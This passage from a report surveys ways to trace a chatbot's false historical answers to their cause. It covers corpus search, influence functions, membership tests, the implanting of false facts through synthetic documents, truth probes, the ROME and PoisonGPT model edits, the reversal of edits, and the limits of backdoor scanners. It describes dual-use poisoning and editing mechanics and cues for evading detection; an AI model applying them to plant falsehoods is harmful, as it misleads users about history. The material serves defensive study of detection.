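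Disclosure rules such as the EU's public summary of training content and California's AB 2013 could make it harder for a developer to hide a rewrite, but only if they require enough detail. A summary that only named sources and gave amounts of text could be almost identical before and after a rewrite, since the pages would still come from Common Crawl and Wikipedia. A description of processing would be more useful if the developer had to state that a model had rewritten the text, and why. Readers can learn more about what TildeOpen might have missed from Bergmanis and colleagues' short description of their Russian filter than they could from a hash of the finished corpus.

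An auditor checking a plan such as xAI's would need the pages from before and after the rewriting, and proof that the developer had trained on the later version. The developer should have to commit to hashes of both versions before the auditor chooses which events to examine. Otherwise, the developer could prepare clean pages for only those events.

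## Tracing an answer to its sources and looking inside the model

If a chatbot dates the Great Fire of London to 1676 and the error seems to come from pretraining, an investigator with access to the training text can use the words of the answer to search for pages that may have caused the mistake. An investigator with only the model can study its parameters and internal calculations instead.

### Searching a corpus for the words of an answer

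The simplest way to trace an answer is to look for training pages that contain the same words. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) does this for the open OLMo models. For a 32-billion-parameter model, it searches 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens, covering the data used from pretraining to instruction tuning.

Reading the whole corpus for every answer would take far too long, so the developers built an index in advance. They treated the text from each position in the corpus onwards as an entry and sorted the entries much as a dictionary sorts words, so that entries beginning with the same words are next to each other. For each word in an answer, the software finds where the text starting at that word would fall in the sorted list. It then compares that text with the two neighbouring entries to find the longest passage, starting at that word, that also appears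 in the corpus.

Many of the matches are stock phrases, so the system scores each one by how common its tokens are:

score = P(token 1) × P(token 2) × … × P(last token)

Here P is a token's share of the training corpus. Long passages with rare words score lowest, and the system keeps about one low-scoring passage for every 20 tokens of the answer. It displays up to ten documents for each passage. In a test on 98 conversations, the main steps averaged 4.5 seconds per answer.

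In one example from Liu and colleagues, a model wrote that Seattle's Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair. The system displayed a web page containing the same words, along with the page's URL, so a user could judge whether the page was reliable.

The researchers measured how relevant the documents were, not whether they had caused the answer. On a scale from 0 to 3, GPT-4o rated the first document 1.82 on average and the first five 1.50. Liu and colleagues warn against treating a match as a cause. A search for the false date of the fire might find a hoax, a page with a misprint and an article that quotes the hoax to refute it. It would miss a page that put the fire a decade after the Great Plague of 1665, though training on that page could also have led the model to give a wrong date.

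*Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested how much rewording affects OLMoTrace by renaming the variables and functions in code snippets and then using OLMoTrace to search for the originals. On a measure that gives full marks when the true source ranks first and half marks when it ranks second, OLMoTrace scored 29.7 to 45.3 percentage points below a rival method for passages longer than 15 tokens. It did better than the rival on passages of seven tokens, which rarely contained a changed name. A campaign that told one false story in many wordings would probably cause the same difficulty.

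Matches may also relate to the wrong part of an answer. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) reports a test of OLMoTrace on a model's moral judgements, in which 86% of the copied tokens were in the model's reasoning, 12% in its explanation and only about 1% in the judgement. A judgement is short, so its share was bound to be low. Still, a match for "broke out in a bakery in Pudding Lane" would not show where a chatbot learned the wrong year.

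The index can also count phrases, which may be more useful than looking at ten matching pages. If 1676 appears more often than 1666 in a corpus, the false pages are a plausible cause of the wrong answer. Counts can also give some evidence that pages were removed, for example if a corpus has thousands of pages about refugees from a famine but almost none about the famine. All of this requires the full training corpus, so outsiders can't do it for ChatGPT or Gemini.

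### Estimating which pages changed the answer

Influence functions are a mathematical way to estimate cause rather than resemblance. They estimate how much an answer's probability would change if one page had counted slightly more in training. The standard formula is

influence = −(g_answer)ᵀ H⁻¹ g_page

Here g_page is a list with one number for each parameter, showing how the penalty on the page changes as that parameter increases. The list g_answer does the same for the logarithm of the answer's probability. H is a table showing how changing one parameter alters another's effect on the average training penalty. Multiplying g_page by the inverse of H converts it into an estimate of how the page changed the parameters' final values. A positive final result means the page made the answer more likely.

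Suppose a model has one parameter, and g_answer is 2, H is 4 and g_page is −6. The influence is −2 × ¼ × (−6) = 3. Giving the page an extra weight of 0.01 would raise the logarithm of the answer's probability by about 0.03, which makes the answer about 3% more likely.

For a model with a billion parameters, the table H has a billion rows and a billion columns. This is far too large to store, so researchers approximate it. They must also calculate g_page for every page they want to compare. For a whole corpus, this takes roughly as much computation as pretraining the model. Liu and colleagues consider influence functions impractical for corpora of trillions of tokens.

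*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) describes the first use of the method on language models with at least 810 million parameters. To check their approximation, the researchers compared its estimates with the effect of giving a passage more weight while keeping the model close to its existing parameters. This tests whether the approximation works near the finished model, but not whether the answer would have been different if the passage had been missing from the start.

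The researchers studied pretrained models, so their results concern how a model became able to give an answer, not why a finished chatbot gave it. The most influential passages also varied with model size. Results from a small copy of a chatbot might therefore point to the wrong passages for the full-sized one.

*TRAK* (2023) describes a test for methods that trace facts to their sources. Researchers train an existing model on short article summaries and keep only the facts that it gets right afterwards but not before. The extra training must have caused the improvement, so a tracing method has to find the summaries responsible. But the summary that states a fact may not be the only one that helped, since others may have taught the model related names or made it better at answering.

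The most direct way to test whether the suspect pages caused the false answer is to train one model with them and one without, as in the experiments on planted brand preferences. This is too expensive for a large chatbot. The test could be run on two small models instead, but a difference between them would show only that the pages can cause the false answer, not that they did so in the chatbot.

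### Testing whether a model saw a particular text

When a developer keeps its corpus private, an investigator can only test for texts they already have. A membership test estimates whether a particular text was in the training data. It usually compares how well the model predicts that text with how well it predicts similar texts that can't have been in the data. If the model predicts the first text much better, it may have been trained on it.

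The test requires the probabilities of individual tokens, which many commercial services hide. Without them, an investigator can check whether the model completes phrases from the text, as Waight and colleagues did with Chinese state media.

Both kinds of test are unreliable for a page that appeared only once or twice, because the short-term memorisation that Choi and colleagues measured has usually faded by the end of training. For most pages, the tests may do little better than guessing. False alarms are also likely, since Bordt and Pawelczyk found that a model can complete passages that never appeared verbatim in its training data.

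Choosing the comparison texts is difficult too. An investigator might compare a suspect article from 2019 with articles written after the model's training ended. The model could predict the older article more accurately simply because its training data included more about the events of 2019.

Membership tests work better on text that a campaign has copied to thousands of sites. But even a correct positive result shows only that the text was in the training data, where it may have appeared in a historian's annotated edition.

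### How firmly models hold implanted facts

A model that gives a false answer may only be repeating a phrase, or it may use the falsehood as it uses other knowledge. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) tested which happens by implanting 24 false claims, one at a time, in an existing 70-billion-parameter Llama chatbot.

For each claim, they started with several paragraphs describing a world in which it was true, including background and consequences. A language model then wrote about 40,000 documents consistent with that account, such as news articles, textbook passages and academic papers. The documents averaged 500 tokens each, for a total of about 20 million per claim. The researchers trained the chatbot on these and an equal number of ordinary web pages.

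They divided the claims into four groups by plausibility. The last column of the table shows the result of a strict test of the model's internal activity on 20 of the claims.

| Kind of claim | Number | Example | Under challenge | Strict internal test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradicts basic knowledge | 9 | Western intelligence agencies invented the Berlin Wall | Often collapsed | Detected |
| Plausible technical error | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Mostly persisted | Detected |
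| False version of a recent event in the model's training data | 5 | Kansas voters removed abortion rights from the state constitution in 2022 | Mostly persisted | Missed 3 of 5 |
| Claim about an event after the model's training data ended | 5 | A 2024 uprising against Syria's president failed | Mostly persisted | Missed all |

Slocum and colleagues tested whether the models used the claims by giving them related tasks. For example, after implanting the false claim that bakers bake cakes at 450°F, they asked for software to control an oven, safety advice for a bakery and an estimate of maintenance costs. Another language model judged whether each answer fitted the true or the false claim, and they left out answers it could not classify. The models generally used the implanted claims in these tasks, except for the least plausible ones.

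This seems to conflict with Tian and Rizoiu's game, in which models repeated a false capital but seldom acted on it. The variety of the training text may explain much of the difference, since the false statements in the game simply named the capital. When Slocum and colleagues made the documents more varied without changing their number, the models' answers to direct questions hardly changed, but the models used the false claim much more in related tasks. A campaign that published memoirs, lesson plans and news reports about an invented atrocity might therefore affect more of a chatbot's answers than one that repeated a single sentence.

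The researchers then told the chatbots that recent training had taught them something false and asked them to answer from common sense. They also asked the chatbots to find the errors in a text containing the planted claim, and had a second chatbot argue against the claim over several turns. In one debate, the second chatbot questioned how a 52–48% vote in Kansas could have had such immediate legal effects. The trained chatbot defended the result by citing high turnout in rural counties, a detail from the false account. In reality, about 59% of voters had rejected the amendment.

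Longer reasoning didn't help either. The researchers implanted six claims in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and had it reason for up to about 1,200 tokens before answering. The model changed its position during this reasoning in at most 10% of cases. Reasoning may therefore fail to correct a planted fact, even though it corrected most of the harmful medical advice in Kaplan's test.

The claims also carried over from English to Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean, and were at least as firmly established in larger models as in smaller ones. Churina and colleagues had found only a partial effect in Russian, but they used much smaller models and a different kind of training text.

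Putting the false claim in the system prompt had a weaker effect. Chatbots given a persuasive prompt used the claim in related tasks but often abandoned it when challenged. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) reports a similar weakness even in models trained to accept facts supplied in a prompt. If a chatbot keeps giving a false answer when challenged, that is therefore some evidence that the answer comes from training and not from hidden instructions.

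When a simulated web search returned a detailed true account, the trained models gave the false answer much less often. But a detailed false account swayed the unmodified model about as strongly, so a model's agreement with a retrieved page is weak evidence about its training.

The claims that contradicted basic knowledge were the hardest to implant. These included the claims that the Berlin Wall was invented and that the Great Wall of China runs under the Pacific to California. Another was a false law of gravity, which one model used to solve physics problems but identified as false when asked to check a text containing it. A chatbot may therefore deny a famous event outright in its ordinary answers but drop the denial when someone challenges it.

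Less extreme falsehoods are a greater concern, since many historical disputes are about the size of a vote, the cause of a famine or who gave an order. The probability the original model assigned to a false claim predicted fairly well how deeply training would implant it. A tester could therefore use an older model to find events for which a false account already seems plausible before trusting a new version.

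The researchers added a warning to each document saying that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false, but this made only the least plausible claims harder to implant. Naming well-known institutions as sources also made little difference. A developer therefore can't assume that labelling propaganda in the training data will stop a model from learning its claims.

The false answers usually emerged after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or one to five million tokens, which is a large amount for a single claim. As in most of the other retraining experiments, no later training diluted the effect. The main comparison was with the unmodified chatbot, not a matched control trained on true accounts. The lack of such a control matters less here than it would for general accuracy, because forgetting alone is unlikely to make a model defend one specific false story.

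### What probes can and can't detect

A probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, the numbers the model calculates while processing text. Slocum and colleagues trained one on 200 true and false statements about which categories people, companies and other subjects belong to. They then applied it to the implanted claims.

For most claims outside the least plausible group, the probe classified the planted version as true and the real fact as false. It gave similar results when the false claim was only in the prompt. Such a probe estimates what the model represents as true, so it can't reveal that the model learned a falsehood.

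In a stricter test, the researchers implanted 20 false claims and 20 true ones in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and added 20 subjects they had not implanted. They trained a probe on 59 of these subjects, tested it on the remaining one and repeated this for each subject. Including implanted truths helped ensure that the probe wasn't just detecting recent training on artificial text.

This probe detected most of the false claims, but it missed all those about events after the model's training data ended and three of the five about recent events before that. A false vote count in a lesser-known election would probably resemble these missed claims more than the invented claim about the Berlin Wall.

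The results also depended on how the researchers made the documents. The artificial documents used words suggesting surprise far more often than ordinary web pages, and the researchers think the probe partly relied on this. Asking the models whether they held any surprising beliefs often revealed the planted claim for the same reason. A real campaign might present its account as common knowledge, which would remove this clue for both methods.

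An outside investigator would also lack the examples used to train the strict probe, which were other claims that the researchers had implanted and knew to be false. To repeat the method, an investigator would need the chatbot's parameters and would have to implant test claims in a copy of it. For a contested event, investigators would also have to agree on which statements to label as true.

### Editing a model's parameters directly

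Someone with a copy of a model can make it give a false answer without changing any training text. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of methods for studying models' internal workings, explains a well-known technique called ROME. Software scrambles the model's internal version of a prompt, then restores the normal activity of one layer at a time. The layer that brings back the right answer is a likely place to change the fact. The software then alters a matrix, or table of parameters, in that layer:

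new matrix = old matrix + u vᵀ

For an internal input *x*, this adds *u* × (*v* · *x*) to the layer's output. The list *v* matches the model's representation of the chosen subject, and *u* pushes the output towards the new answer. If the input is unrelated to the subject, *v* · *x* is close to zero and the output hardly changes.

In the best-known demonstration, *PoisonGPT* (2023), Huynh and Hardouin edited GPT-J-6B, an open 6-billion-parameter model from the research group EleutherAI, so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first man to land on the Moon. They uploaded the edited model to Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, under a name that left out the "h" in EleutherAI. They wanted to show that a school might unknowingly use such a model to teach history.

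They also reported that the edited model's accuracy on the ToxiGen benchmark differed from the original's by only 0.1%. This is weak evidence that the edit was hard to detect, because ToxiGen tests how models handle hateful language. *Benchmarking Safety Risks of Knowledge-Intensive Reasoning under Malicious Knowledge Editing* (2026) provides better evidence. After researchers used ROME to plant misinformation in an 8-billion-parameter Llama chatbot, its accuracy fell by only 1.1 percentage points on each of two general question sets.

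Huynh and Hardouin worked for Mithril Security, which was developing a product to prove where models came from, so it had an interest in publicising the danger. In a press report collected by the AI Incident Database, Huynh called the model "mostly an educational example with little impact". Anyone who suspected the copy could have compared its hash with the hash of EleutherAI's original. The risk is greater when the first public version already contains an edit.

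Direct edits may also be easier to expose by questioning. Slocum and colleagues tried a newer editing method, AlphaEdit, on their 24 claims. It often changed one detail without producing a consistent account, and the model edited on the Kansas claim still gave the correct result when they challenged it. The comparison was somewhat unfair because AlphaEdit changes short facts, so the researchers had to break each account into many single sentences. Changing only a model's answer about who first walked on the Moon would be easier.

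### Detecting and reversing edits

An investigator may be able to read the traces that an edit leaves in a model's parameters. Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, trained parts of a model to identify a planted answer from an edited matrix, without being shown the question. They trained on 600 example edits and tested on others. Across four models and two versions of ROME, the method identified the planted answer 88.5% to 99.7% of the time. For kinds of fact absent from the training examples, accuracy was 85.5% to 99.7%.

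In the Moon example, the method might produce "Yuri Gagarin", and the investigator would then have to work out which question now had that answer. The method requires the edited model's parameters, knowledge of which matrix to examine and enough example edits to train it, but not the original model or a list of suspect facts.

Youssef and colleagues also found a way to undo edits. Any matrix is a sum of simpler matrices, which software can sort by size:

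edited matrix = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + s₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

The numbers s₁, s₂ and so on run from largest to smallest. An edit has to push one answer very strongly, so the first few terms tend to contain much of the edit. Removing those terms may remove the edit while leaving most of the model's other knowledge in place.

The researchers tested this on 310 edits. At its best setting for each model, the method restored the original next token in about 94% of cases for GPT2-XL, 80% for GPT-J and Llama 3, and 63% for Qwen2.5. The newer models were harder to repair partly because their edits were spread over more terms. In Qwen2.5, about a quarter of the planted answers remained even after the researchers removed more than ten terms.

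Removing every edit could also undo useful ones, such as a developer's update to the name of a country's leader. *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage* (2026) describes an attempt to reverse only the edits an investigator has identified as harmful. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that edits to many facts depend on a small set of shared parameters, which may make the edits easier to find.

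An investigator who has the model from before and after an update can compare the two versions directly. *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models* (2026) reports that the changed parameters can reveal what somebody edited. A regulator could therefore check whether an update made only the corrections its developer described. The paper also describes a way to camouflage edits, which protects private information but could interfere with that check.

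All of these methods look for signs of direct editing. Training on false documents can change parameters in many layers through thousands of small steps, mixed in with the changes from everything else the model learns. These methods would therefore probably miss a false account of a massacre that a model had learned from web pages.

### Why trigger scanners miss false facts

A backdoor scanner looks for planted behaviour that depends on a trigger. It can try many short strings of text, looking for one that causes the same abrupt change across unrelated prompts. It can also look for unusual internal activity when the model encounters a possible trigger. Both methods rely on the model behaving differently with the trigger than without it.

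A false fact learned without a trigger produces no such difference. A model that has learned the wrong year for the Great Fire gives that year when asked directly, so a scanner has no hidden phrase to find. Newer scanners, including those from 2026, have the same limitation if they depend on finding a trigger.

A scanner also could not treat the name of the event as the trigger. Adding "the Great Fire of London" to a prompt changes the output of an unaltered model too, because the model starts writing about the fire. To recognise the changed output as suspicious, the scanner would have to fact-check it against the correct year.

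Scanners remain useful if someone hides false history behind a trigger. A clean scan would be evidence against that kind of attack but would provide no information about the chatbot's ordinary answers.

The table compares the access each method needs and the evidence for using it on history.

| Method | Access needed | Tested on | Historical claims in the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact-match search | Full training corpus | Chatbot conversations, altered computer code and moral judgements | One true example, the Space Needle |
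| Influence functions and fact tracing | Parameters and training text | Pretrained models and facts from short summaries | No planted false history |
| Membership tests | Token probabilities and the suspect text | Ordinary training passages | No planted false history |
| Related tasks and challenges | Ability to question the model | 24 implanted claims | Yes, including the Berlin Wall and the Kansas vote |
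| Truth probes | Internal activations and labelled statements | Implanted true and false claims | Yes, including the Berlin Wall |
| Reading or reversing edits | Parameters, plus example edits to read the planted answer | Short facts planted by direct editing | No accounts of historical events |
| Backdoor scanners | Usually the parameters | Behaviour that depends on a trigger | Not designed to check historical claims |
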